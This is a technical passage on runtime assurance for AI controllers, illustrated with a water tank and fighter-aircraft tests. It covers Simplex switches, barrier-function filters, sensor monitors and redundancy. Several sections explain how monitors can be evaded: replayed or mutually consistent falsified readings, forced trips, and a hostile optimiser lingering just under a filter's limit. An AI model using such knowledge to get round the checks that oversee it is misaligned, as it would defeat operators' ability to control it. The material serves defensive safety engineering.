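1. **Read the state.** The monitor takes 4.50 m from its own sensor and adds 0.05 m, because the sensor may read low. The level could be 4.55 m.
2. **Predict the effect of the command.** Before the next check, the level could rise by another 0.025 m, to 4.575 m.
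3. **Test whether that state is recoverable.** From there, the fallback would need 5 seconds to send its command and 60 seconds to close the valve. The level could rise by 0.325 m in that time, to 4.90 m, which is below the rim.
4. **Pass the command or switch.** Here the command passes. At a reading of 4.60 m the same sum gives 5.00 m, so the fallback takes over.

The test looks one cycle ahead because the monitor cannot intervene again until the next check.

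If the monitor always assumes maximum inflow, the four steps reduce to comparing the reading with 4.60 m. A monitor that uses the actual command can let the optimiser keep control for a while above 4.60 m when the net inflow is low. For example, at 0.1 cubic metres a second, the level would rise by only 0.07 m in 70 seconds. This is safe only if the outflow cannot suddenly stop.

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan et al.) traces the name "Simplex" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control software while a system is running. If the new controller misbehaved, the old one took over. In 2001 Lui Sha described the general idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The arrangement suits AI because the switch doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works.

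NASA researchers have proved this with a computer-checked proof. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat the AI as a black box and show that the whole system stays safe if three conditions hold:

- The system starts in a safe state that either passes the switch's test or is one the fallback can handle.
- While the AI is in control and the switch checks often enough, the system stays safe, and whenever the test fails, the fallback can handle the state it inherits.
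- From any such state, the fallback keeps the system safe.

The middle condition limits the time between checks. In one example, an AI-controlled drone follows another, and the fallback brakes if it gets too close. The proof works only if the time between checks is no longer than the drone takes to brake from top to minimum speed. The researchers found this requirement while constructing the proof.

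### Checking the fallback's plan during operation

The original architecture requires engineers to prove the fallback safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that there is no direct way to construct a proven fallback and switch for nonlinear systems, which include most aircraft. In their version, a trusted checker tests the fallback's plans during operation:

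1. The AI proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller works out a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe.
3. The checker simulates the plan. If the system stays within its limits throughout, and would remain safe if the last command continued forever, the checker stores the plan and carries out its first command, which is the AI's.
4. If the plan fails, the checker discards it and carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

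For the tank, a plan could be "maximum inflow for 5 seconds, then close the valve and keep it closed". The checker always holds one plan that has passed the check, so the tank stays safe even if the optimiser and the fallback both produce nonsense. If checking a new plan takes too long, the system follows the stored one.

Some proof in advance may still be necessary. If the tank feeds a cooling circuit, no fixed valve position stays safe forever, so the plan has to end by handing over to a controller that holds the level. Engineers have to prove that this controller works.

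Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback used neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft, so it was unreliable with more than two. The checker had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
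|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the checker had a different benefit than in the other two results. The networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours, and the checker let them fly closer to their intended routes. In a separate simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle without colliding. The checker rejected the AI's proposed course ten times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum of 1.7.

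These are single runs from chosen starting points, so they don't give a failure rate. The 15 aircraft cleared the limit by six inches, a margin that is meaningful only if the simulation is exact. Speed could also be a problem. The system chose new commands every 2 seconds, but a laptop that simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time would take about 8 seconds to simulate 30 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another. A real fleet would need faster computers or shorter plans.

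### Safety filters

A safety filter limits how fast the system may approach a limit, and tightens this restriction as the limit gets closer. Let *h* be the distance to the limit. The filter allows a command only if

d*h*/d*t* + *a* · *h* ≥ 0,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the distance changes and *a* is a constant that the designer chooses. Far from the limit, *h* is large and the system may approach quickly. At the limit, *h* is zero and the system may not move any closer. Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function.

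Take a limit of 4.6 m, a level of 4.4 m and *a* = 0.01 per second. The distance *h* is 0.2 m, so the level may rise by at most

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 m/s.

With a surface of 100 square metres, that is a net inflow of 0.2 cubic metres a second. If the optimiser requests 0.5, the filter cuts the request to 0.2. At 4.5 m the filter would allow only 0.1, and at 4.1 m or below the full 0.5. The level can therefore approach 4.6 m but never cross it.

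For the tank, the filter only has to cap one number. An aircraft has several controls and several limits, so its filter usually solves a small optimisation problem each cycle to find the safe command closest to the one requested.

#### How valve delay breaks the filter

This calculation assumes that the inflow changes immediately. Suppose the level is 4.4 m and the net inflow is at the permitted 0.2 when a downstream pump stops, raising the net inflow to 0.5. The filter starts closing the valve, but the level can still rise by the 0.35 m already allowed for detection and closure. That would take it to 4.75 m, which breaks the filter's own limit even though its calculations are correct.

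The tank doesn't overflow in this case, because the 4.6 m limit leaves room for a full closure. If the designer had set the filter's limit at the 5.0 m rim, the same event at 4.8 m would have flooded the site.

Even without sudden events, the valve limits the choice of *a*. When the tank fills as fast as the filter allows, the permitted inflow falls by a fraction *a* every second. A valve that takes 60 seconds to close can keep up only if *a* is at most 1/60 per second, assuming its flow falls evenly and its commands arrive without delay. With *a* = 0.05, the filter would allow full inflow until the level reached 4.5 m, then require a cut three times faster than the valve can make.

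The remedy is to measure the distance from the highest level the tank would reach if the valve started closing now. The system that Singletary and colleagues flew works in this way. It takes *h* as the smallest margin anywhere along the simulated path of its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share in the mix of commands is then

λ = e^(−β*h*)

where β is a constant.

The flights also showed that a small error in the model can let the aircraft exceed a limit. The system capped the g-force command at 4 g because, according to the model, the aircraft would then never exceed 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard, the commands stayed within the cap, but the measured g-force overshot it by a fraction of a g. The overshoot was harmless at 4 g, but it confirms the warning from Hobbs and colleagues that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system deviates significantly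 from its model.

A human flew the aircraft in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) instead applies a filter to the output of a neural network trained by trial and error, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the same aircraft.

#### What an assessor needs to see

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) examines how a filtered neural network could meet US military airworthiness criteria. It calls for evidence including approved limits, checked models of the aircraft and its disturbances, documented delays and a reviewed derivation of each barrier function. Engineers must also show that the filter can satisfy all the limits at once, because an aircraft near a mountain and just under forbidden airspace may have no command that avoids both.

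They identified two criteria that a complex neural network could not practically meet by the usual methods. The filter offers a way to meet one of them, which is to plan the verification of every function. It only partly meets the other, which is to eliminate software's contribution to hazards, because it covers only the hazards that its limits describe. The tank's filter, for example, does not stop the optimiser from wearing out the valve.

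### Switching or filtering

Filtering interferes less because the optimiser keeps working near the limit and there is no sudden handover. This is valuable for a fighter aircraft, which may need to operate at its limits for long periods.

But a filter needs a command to correct, so it is little use when the AI crashes or stops sending commands. It also leaves a faulty or hostile AI in control. An attacker who controls the optimiser could hold the tank just under the filter's limit all day, ready to exploit any other failure. A switch would remove the optimiser. A filter can also hide a bad model, because the plant keeps running normally while the filter corrects thousands of commands. Operators should see how often the filter intervenes and by how much.

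Designers can use both a filter and a switch. The tank could have a filter with a limit of 4.5 m and a switch that acts at 4.60 m. With *a* = 0.01, the filter begins to reduce full inflow at 4.0 m, the highest target the optimiser may choose, so it rarely affects normal operation. The gap between the two limits keeps ripples from triggering the switch. If the level still reaches 4.60 m, either the filter has failed or something has happened that it could not handle. Either is a good reason to take control from the AI.

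### Giving control back

If the optimiser gets control back as soon as the level drops below 4.60 m, control may switch back and forth between the two controllers indefinitely. Suppose a fault makes the optimiser always command maximum inflow, and the tank drains at 2 millimetres a second when the valve is closed. If control returned at 4.55 m, the valve would close about every five minutes, or almost 300 times a day.

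Hysteresis, the use of separate levels for takeover and return, slows this down. If control returns only at 3.5 m, the valve closes about 80 times a day. That is still far too many, because the optimiser remains faulty. The switch therefore also needs to count takeovers and lock the optimiser out after a set number. Under the tank's risk budget, a second activation within a year is already a reason to withdraw the optimiser's authority.

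Switching back and forth between controllers can also make a system unstable, even when each controller would be stable alone, because one may keep undoing the other's corrections. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues list this among the main problems to solve when adding a fallback to a neural network (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). They built a Simplex system for a balancing pendulum and a small rover, with the AI and the safety functions in separate partitions on one chip, and report that it prevented faults caused by the learned component. They suggest using hysteresis or blending the two controllers' commands when control returns to the AI.

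Slagel and colleagues prove that returning control to the AI can be safe if the return has its own condition, one that guarantees the switch's ordinary test will pass again. They also give a way to prove that the system can reach a state that meets this condition. This proof shows only that at least one possible sequence of events leads there, so engineers still have to check that the system recovers under realistic conditions.

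Black-Box Simplex returns control to the AI as soon as one of the AI's proposals passes the check. That suits collision avoidance, where one bad proposal may mean little, but it seems too lenient for a plant. Before the tank's optimiser regains control, the level should be well below the limit, the optimiser's recommendations should have looked sensible for an hour or so without being carried out, and an operator should know why it was overruled.

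### False trips and forced trips

The monitor checks the tank 17,280 times a day. If a wave or electrical noise pushes one reading in 100,000 above the limit, the fallback takes over unnecessarily about every six days.

The monitor could wait for two high readings in a row before taking over. This would add 5 seconds to the response, so the takeover level would have to drop from 4.60 to 4.575 m. If errors were independent, false trips would almost disappear, but a wave may well last longer than 5 seconds and distort both readings. A damped sensor pipe, which smooths out waves, might help more, though the takeover calculation would have to include its delay.

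The acceptable number of false trips depends on their consequences. If the fallback holds the tank at 2.5 m, a false trip wastes a little electricity. If the fallback shuts off a cooling supply, a false trip can cause an accident. In a fighter with Auto GCAS, a false trip can lead the pilot to switch off the protection.

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by forcing trips, without having to defeat the AI. A false reading of 4.7 m from the monitor's sensor would close the tank's inlet, and blocking the optimiser's messages could also trigger the fallback. An enemy who knows the limits of an uncrewed fighter could try to lure it to the edge of its permitted area, so that the safety system takes it out of the fight.

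A lockout makes such attacks more effective, because two forced trips would disable the optimiser until someone restores it. The designer can reduce this problem by recording the cause of each trip and counting only dangerous commands from the optimiser towards the lockout. Missing or contradictory data should still put the conventional controller in charge and raise a security alert, but the optimiser can return once the data have been sound for some time. A clever attacker may disguise one cause as the other, so the best defence is a fallback good enough that forcing a trip achieves little.

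### What ASTM and NASA recommend

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for runtime assurance on aircraft. The standards body ASTM International published the first edition in 2017 and a second in 2021. It divides the architecture into five roles:

| Role in the standard | What it does | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Does the main job but is not fully trusted | The AI optimiser |
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data and passes on what the other parts can trust | Rejects stale or impossible level readings |
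| Safety Monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects the response | Tests whether the fallback could still prevent an overflow |
| RTA Switch | Connects the selected controller | Determines whose command reaches the valve |
| Recovery Function | Keeps the whole system safe | Closes the valve or holds the level at 2.5 m |

The monitor can watch the AI's commands or only the behaviour of the whole aircraft. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who described the second edition while it was being prepared, every condition in which the AI may operate needs a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can deal with it. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid the AI to operate in that condition.

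The recovery can be crude. On a German cargo drone that flew over unpopulated land, the system ended the flight if the drone left its permitted area, so that it could not reach a town.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, NASA, 2023) makes recommendations that mostly agree with the standard. Whatever disables the AI must not also disable the monitor or the fallback. The fallback must work from any state in which the monitor might switch to it, switching between the AI and the fallback must not cause instability, and the added software must not introduce new security vulnerabilities. The paper accepts more false alarms where the danger is greater. It also recommends recording system data for later analysis, which would let an operator tell false and forced trips from real ones.

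Brat and Pai disagree with the ASTM standard about how much assurance the AI itself needs. ASTM promotes runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the usual aviation development process, but warns designers against using it as a substitute for good design. Brat and Pai would keep all the ordinary assurance requirements for the AI, as a defence against harmful interactions that nobody predicted. Their position is safer but gives up much of the saving, since no one yet knows how to meet some of those requirements for a neural network. ASTM's approach seems sufficient for the tank, but Brat and Pai's caution is easier to justify for an aircraft with many interacting limits.

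### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues flew their system, is the best-known aircraft to fly AI under this kind of protection. Its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that just after a trip things still look as if they are going wrong, and then they slowly improve.

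The limits are tighter than the aircraft can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network would have its own runtime assurance and the safety trips would act as a second switch around it.

The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that AI programs flew the aircraft 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. Engineers could change a program after a flight and fly the new version within hours, which an official credited to the safety trips. Because the safety case rested on the trips, a new program didn't require a new safety case. DARPA reported some differences from simulation but no major problems.

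In 2023 the AI fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in total and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the gap in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves a human very little time to step in. The safety pilots had a switch to disconnect the AI but never had to use it during the dogfights.

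In autumn 2025 the Have Remy project tested at least five AI programs against simulated missiles in about six flights. Aerospace America describes how the crew took off, chose a program on a tablet and pressed "go". They took back control when the AI had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters, so this was always a human decision. In one case the AI banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Strangeness alone is no reason for a flight-safety system to stop a manoeuvre that stays within the limits.

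Two more programmes flew in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, a figure that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* attributes to Lockheed Martin. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that HAVE HOLIDAYS tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. The Air Force did not describe the rules or report how often the AI's commands would have broken them.

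There is no published count of safety trips for any of these flights. The statement that pilots never used their switch covers only manual disconnection during the dogfights, so automatic trips may still have occurred. Without a count, a record free of accidents could mean either that the AI seldom approached a limit or that trips prevented accidents on every flight. A useful report would give the number of trips per flight hour, their causes, how many were false and any limits the aircraft exceeded anyway.

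Even a good trip record on the X-62A would not transfer directly to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which is uncrewed. On the X-62A, the last step after a trip is to hand control to a person in the cockpit.

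## Monitoring sensors and learned models

Every calculation the monitor uses to decide whether the fallback should take over starts from a reading of the tank's level. Suppose the monitor's sensor sticks at 4.2 m while the optimiser fills the tank at the maximum rate. The monitor adds its margins to 4.2 m and calculates that the fallback could still recover. It repeats the same correct calculation every 5 seconds until the tank overflows after 160 seconds.

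On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false sensor reading activated MCAS, an automatic flight-control function. According to SRI's *assurance cases*, Boeing first designed MCAS to act only when an accelerometer also measured high g-forces, but dropped that condition when it extended MCAS to gentler manoeuvres.

Designers therefore have to monitor the measurements as well as the AI. They need several kinds of check, because each one misses certain errors.

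### Checking the sensors

The simplest checks look at one sensor at a time:

| Check | Quantity | Alarm at the tank | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The reading | Below −0.05 m or above 5.05 m | Any wrong value inside the tank |
| Rate | Change since the reading 5 seconds earlier | More than 0.05 m, twice the fastest possible rise | Slow drift |
| Stuck value | Spread of the last 20 readings | Less than 1 mm | A recording of old readings |
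| Timing | Age of the newest reading | More than 10 seconds | An old value with a new time stamp |

The range and rate thresholds come from the tank's dimensions and the sensor's accuracy. The stuck-value threshold needs data from the real sensor, because a smooth surface and a coarse sensor can also produce 20 identical readings.

A second check compares the reading with physics. The flow meters tell the monitor how much the level should have changed. If the inflow and outflow meters are each accurate to 0.01 cubic metres a second, the predicted change can be wrong by 0.0002 m for every second that passes. The level sensor can add up to 0.05 m of error at the start and another 0.05 m at the end. After *t* seconds, the monitor should therefore raise an alarm if prediction and reading differ by more than

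0.10 m + 0.0002 m/s × *t*.

If the sensor freezes while the tank fills at the maximum rate, the difference passes this threshold after just over 20 seconds. The check misses a frozen sensor when the net inflow is smaller than the meters' combined error, but the tank then fills so slowly that other checks have more than an hour to find the fault. It also misses an attacker who falsifies the level and both flow readings so that they agree with each other.

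Geometry can also be used to check measurements from a camera. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) describes a neural network that marks the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates its error for each. The software then finds the aircraft position that best fits the marked corners and calculates where the corners should appear from there. It divides each gap between the marked and calculated corners by the expected error, squares the results and adds them up.

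The corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation use up six, which leaves two to check. If the network's error estimates are right, the score exceeds a value *x* with probability e^(−*x*/2). For one false alarm in 1,000 images, the threshold is

*x* = −2 ln(0.001) ≈ 13.8.

On one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. Introducing that error across the test images produced scores clearly separate from the normal ones. But the network's error estimates were about 20 per cent too small, which by this formula raises the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000. The check also fails if all the corners shift together, because a different aircraft position may then fit them perfectly.

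### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Sensors can work perfectly and still give the model a situation that its training did not cover. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds runways in images:

1. The first checks the operating conditions. It uses other sensors to confirm that the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway.
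2. The second checks whether the image looks familiar. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and rejects images with values in, say, the most extreme 1 per cent of the training data.
3. The third looks inside the network. It records the range of internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside that range.

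Specifying the operating conditions was useful before any monitor ran. Only 64 per cent of the training images met the conditions, and the team removed the rest.

Each added measurement increases the share of ordinary images rejected. If the threshold for each of the four image properties rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images and the rejections are independent, the four thresholds together reject 3.9 per cent. The second monitor can also miss an image with ordinary brightness but unusual content, such as a vehicle on the runway.

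Dario and colleagues point out that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones. They therefore judge a monitor by how often it rejects images that produce wrong outputs, how often it lets such images through, and how often it rejects images that produce correct outputs.

Engineers should check combinations of inputs to the tank's optimiser as well as single values. Heavy rain and a high electricity price may each be common in the training data but never occur together.

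### Why a model's own confidence is not enough

Many models output a confidence score with each answer, and the obvious monitor rejects answers whose score falls below a threshold chosen on test data. This works worst under distribution shift. A model learns its confidence scores from the same examples as its answers, so training corrects false confidence only on the kinds of input those examples contain. In an unprecedented storm, a forecast and its confidence score can both be wrong. Valentin and colleagues added their geometric check for this reason.

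*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an image looks valid and the output is confident, but the internal features the network normally relies on are absent. The paper proposes discarding such outputs. To do this, engineers must first identify which features matter, which is much harder than reading a confidence score.

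Conformal methods put a guaranteed error rate on a model's predictions without trusting its confidence. Suppose a model forecasts the tank's outflow for the next half hour:

1. The engineers set aside 999 past forecasts that played no part in training.
2. They calculate the size of each forecast's error and sort the errors.
3. They take the 990th smallest, because 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990. Say it is 0.03 cubic metres a second.
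4. They report each new forecast as a range of plus or minus 0.03.

The range will contain the true outflow at least 99 per cent of the time, even for a bad model, though the range will then be wide. The monitor can raise an alarm when the range is too wide for safe control or when an outflow falls outside it.

The guarantee assumes that the new case and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds in the storm either. The 99 per cent is also an average over all conditions. If storms make up 1 per cent of the half hours, the range could be wrong in every storm and still meet the 99 per cent guarantee.

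Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. With *n* past cases, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 cases. A sensor read every second supplies that many in 28 hours, but neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so they are far from exchangeable.

### Checking outputs over time and slow drift

A model's outputs should also make sense as a sequence. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu wrote such rules for a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. One rule tolerates a heading error of more than 10 degrees in either direction if it lasts less than 2 seconds, since the steering controller smooths out short errors. Another allows no more than three errors of this size in 20 seconds. The team used simulated runs to find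 suitable thresholds. These rules detect outputs that jump or oscillate, but not outputs that steadily follow the wrong line.

Slow drift needs a monitor with memory. A common method, the cumulative sum, adds up small errors:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *d*),

where *x* is the latest error and *d* is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose the monitor compares the tank's two level sensors every hour, with an allowance of 0.005 m and an alarm when *S* exceeds 0.05 m. A gap of 0.01 m is unremarkable on its own, but if it persists it triggers the alarm after 11 hours. The method misses a steady gap smaller than the allowance, and two sensors that drift together.

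*Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* applies the same sum to a conformal measure of how unusual recent inputs look. A rising sum is evidence that the exchangeability assumption no longer holds. The alarm threshold comes from recorded data.

Drift can also make a good detector useless by changing what normal readings look like. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) examines two detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant. Both scored a random attack reading above a random normal one more than 80 per cent of the time. But with thresholds set on the normal training data, they flagged about 80 per cent of later normal readings. On data from a water-distribution test plant, updating the reference for "normal" clearly improved three detectors. Engineers should find out why the data changed before they update the reference, or the monitor may treat a failing sensor's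 readings as normal.

### How many alarms are real

A monitor that checks once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one in 100,000 goes wrong, it raises 315 false alarms. Suppose three real events happen in a year and the monitor detects 95 per cent of them, or 2.85 on average. The share of alarms that are real is then

2.85 ÷ (2.85 + 315) ≈ 0.009,

which is under 1 per cent. Perfect detection would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from the millions of checks made when nothing is wrong.

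Published test results can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise in operation. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports that a small neural network caught 13,387 of 13,495 anomalies in water-treatment data, or 99.2 per cent, with 342 false alarms. Almost 98 per cent of its alarms were real, but only because 45 per cent of the test cases were anomalies. It raised false alarms on 2.1 per cent of normal cases, which at one check a second would mean about 1,800 a day. *PhaseNet++* (2026) sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of validation scores. If those scores represent normal operation, this threshold builds in a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, or about 864 a day at the same checking rate.

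The monitor could require three alarms in a row before it reacts. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in 10^15, or one false alarm in about 30 million years. However, the monitor would react two checks later. With the tank's 5-second checks, this delay would lower the takeover level from 4.60 to 4.55 m. The monitor would also miss any event that lasts for fewer than three checks.

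But errors are seldom independent, since one wave or dirty lens can affect many checks in a row. Suppose each wrong check has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 315 wrong checks then come in about 32 runs, averaging ten checks each. Of these runs, 81 per cent last at least three checks, so about 26 false alarms a year remain. The rule has removed only a fifth of the false episodes, and about one alarm in ten is real.

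Combining checks that fail for different reasons helps more. For example, a wave may disturb the level sensor for ten seconds without affecting the flow meters. Monitors that share a weakness with the AI or with each other help much less. Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. An alarm that is usually false can still justify holding the tank at 2.5 m for an hour, which causes little disruption, but it should not wake an operator who already has too many alarms.

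### Detecting attacks on a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, or about three false alarms a day at one check every 30 seconds. The study added the same types of simulated attack to recordings from a real test facility that circulates hot liquid sodium and to data from a standard chemical plant simulator.

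The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged. The classical detectors use older statistical methods, such as checking whether sensors still vary together in the usual way.

| Attack | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
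| Small set-point changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| False oscillation in the flow readings | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the real plant, at least one classical detector flagged essentially all the altered readings in seven of nine attacks, while the neural networks never flagged more than 12 per cent. Detectors that did well on the simulator tended to do relatively well on the plant too, but their detection rates were different. A designer can use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but needs data from the real plant to estimate how well they will work there.

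Detection also depended on which quantity the detector used. One classical detector used only the rate of change of the readings, so it could not detect a constant offset. It also scored frozen sensors as more normal than healthy ones, because healthy readings always contain some noise. A detector that compared the readings themselves found the frozen sensors easily. A plant therefore needs both kinds of detector.

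These figures are based on individual readings, so a detector that flags 10 per cent of them may still detect the attack. They may also overstate the detectors' performance, because the detectors were trained on normal data from the same period and Blakely altered recordings instead of attacking the equipment.

No detector caught replayed readings, which are real data recorded earlier during normal operation. Authenticated messages with sequence numbers can stop an attacker on the network from replaying old readings. If the attacker has compromised the sensor itself, the controller can make a small change to the inflow at a random moment and check that the level responds. An extra 0.05 cubic metres a second for ten minutes should raise the level by 0.3 m, which an old recording will not show.

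### The aircraft-taxiing studies

Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses several of these monitors with one learned component. A camera on the wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, automatically searched a flight simulator for conditions that made the system fail. Under some of these conditions, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network on what the search found removed several of the failures.

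*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann of NASA, reports simulations in which a network trained only on images from 9 a.m. worked well until early afternoon. After 2 p.m. the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in front of the camera, and the system effectively stopped working.

The NASA researchers added monitors for image brightness, fog, and outputs that jumped suddenly or stayed the same for too long. They found that dirt on the lens mattered only in certain parts of the image, so their monitor ignores it elsewhere, which avoids many false alarms. When dirt covers a critical area, the system switches to a second network that is less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt.

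One rule allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. This window looks too wide, since performance had already dropped after 2 p.m. Time of day is also a poor proxy for the real cause, the shadow's position, which depends on the season and the direction of the runway.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace checked the aircraft's position with three monitors that estimate its distance from the centreline without the neural network. One uses GPS, another conventional image processing and the third motion sensors. The system continually selects the monitor with the highest estimated confidence. A fourth monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, but the system uses it only to help decide when to resume after an intervention.

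The system can order the aircraft to slow down or halt, depending on its position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft blocks the runway less often. The engineers tested this with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace describes the test as a simulated defect on Boeing's taxiing platform. Neither account gives a detection or false-alarm rate, or mentions driving a real aircraft.

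*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) replaces separate alarms with a single number, the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline. A model updates this probability from the network's estimates, the aircraft's earlier positions and a detector of unfamiliar images. When the detector flags an image, the model stops treating it as good evidence of the aircraft's position. The model can also use this probability to forecast trouble a few steps ahead, but the team tested it only in a simulator.

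Boeing (2025) reports that in 2025 it taxied a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, on a runway at a NASA site in California. The pilots on board were largely hands-off, and the surrounding airport traffic was simulated. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, adds that the system used machine learning and that the tests were part of a joint project with EASA. Boeing does not mention the Collins or NASA monitors, so the tests are evidence only for the taxiing system.

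Ancel, Moore and colleagues flight-tested simpler monitors in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, using a drone with monitors for its battery, radio link, navigation and autopilot. For satellite navigation, they set the warning threshold at 8 satellites or a position uncertainty of 5 m, and the failure threshold at 6 satellites or 10 m. The monitors treated the autopilot as failed if its regular signal disappeared for more than 10 seconds.

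In the first 61 flights, the monitors only recorded what they would have done. In the next 54, they could make the drone hover, fly to a landing point or land at once. The drone was real, but the buildings and crowds it had to avoid were virtual. The tank's owner could likewise record alarms for a few months to measure the false-alarm rate before allowing any alarm to close the valve.

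## Adding redundancy without shared failures

The tank overflows if its monitor's only sensor sticks at 4.2 m and no other check detects the fault. One remedy is to add a second channel, another complete chain of sensor, logic and valve that can stop the inflow on its own. How much this helps depends on how often both channels fail for the same reason.

### What a second channel is worth

Suppose each channel fails once in every thousand demands, meaning occasions when the protection has to act. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with a probability of

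0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once per million demands. Now suppose 10 per cent of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both. The probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about once per 10,000 demands. The second channel has made the protection 10 times more reliable, not 1,000 times. Common causes now account for over 99 per cent of the joint failures, so a third channel with the same weakness would add almost nothing.

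Engineers can rarely measure that 10 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two channels fail together less than once per million demands, they would need about 3 million tests without a joint failure. If they could assume the channels fail independently, about 3,700 failure-free tests of each would be enough, by a formula that *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives for neural networks. But *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

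### What each kind of pair still shares

| Pair | What the second part protects against | What can still defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Worn parts, a cut cable, one computer crashing | Any design fault |
| Separately trained models | Some errors peculiar to one model | Difficult inputs, gaps or wrong labels in similar training data |
| Different methods, such as a neural network and a physics calculation | Faults in one method | A bad sensor that feeds both, a mistaken requirement |
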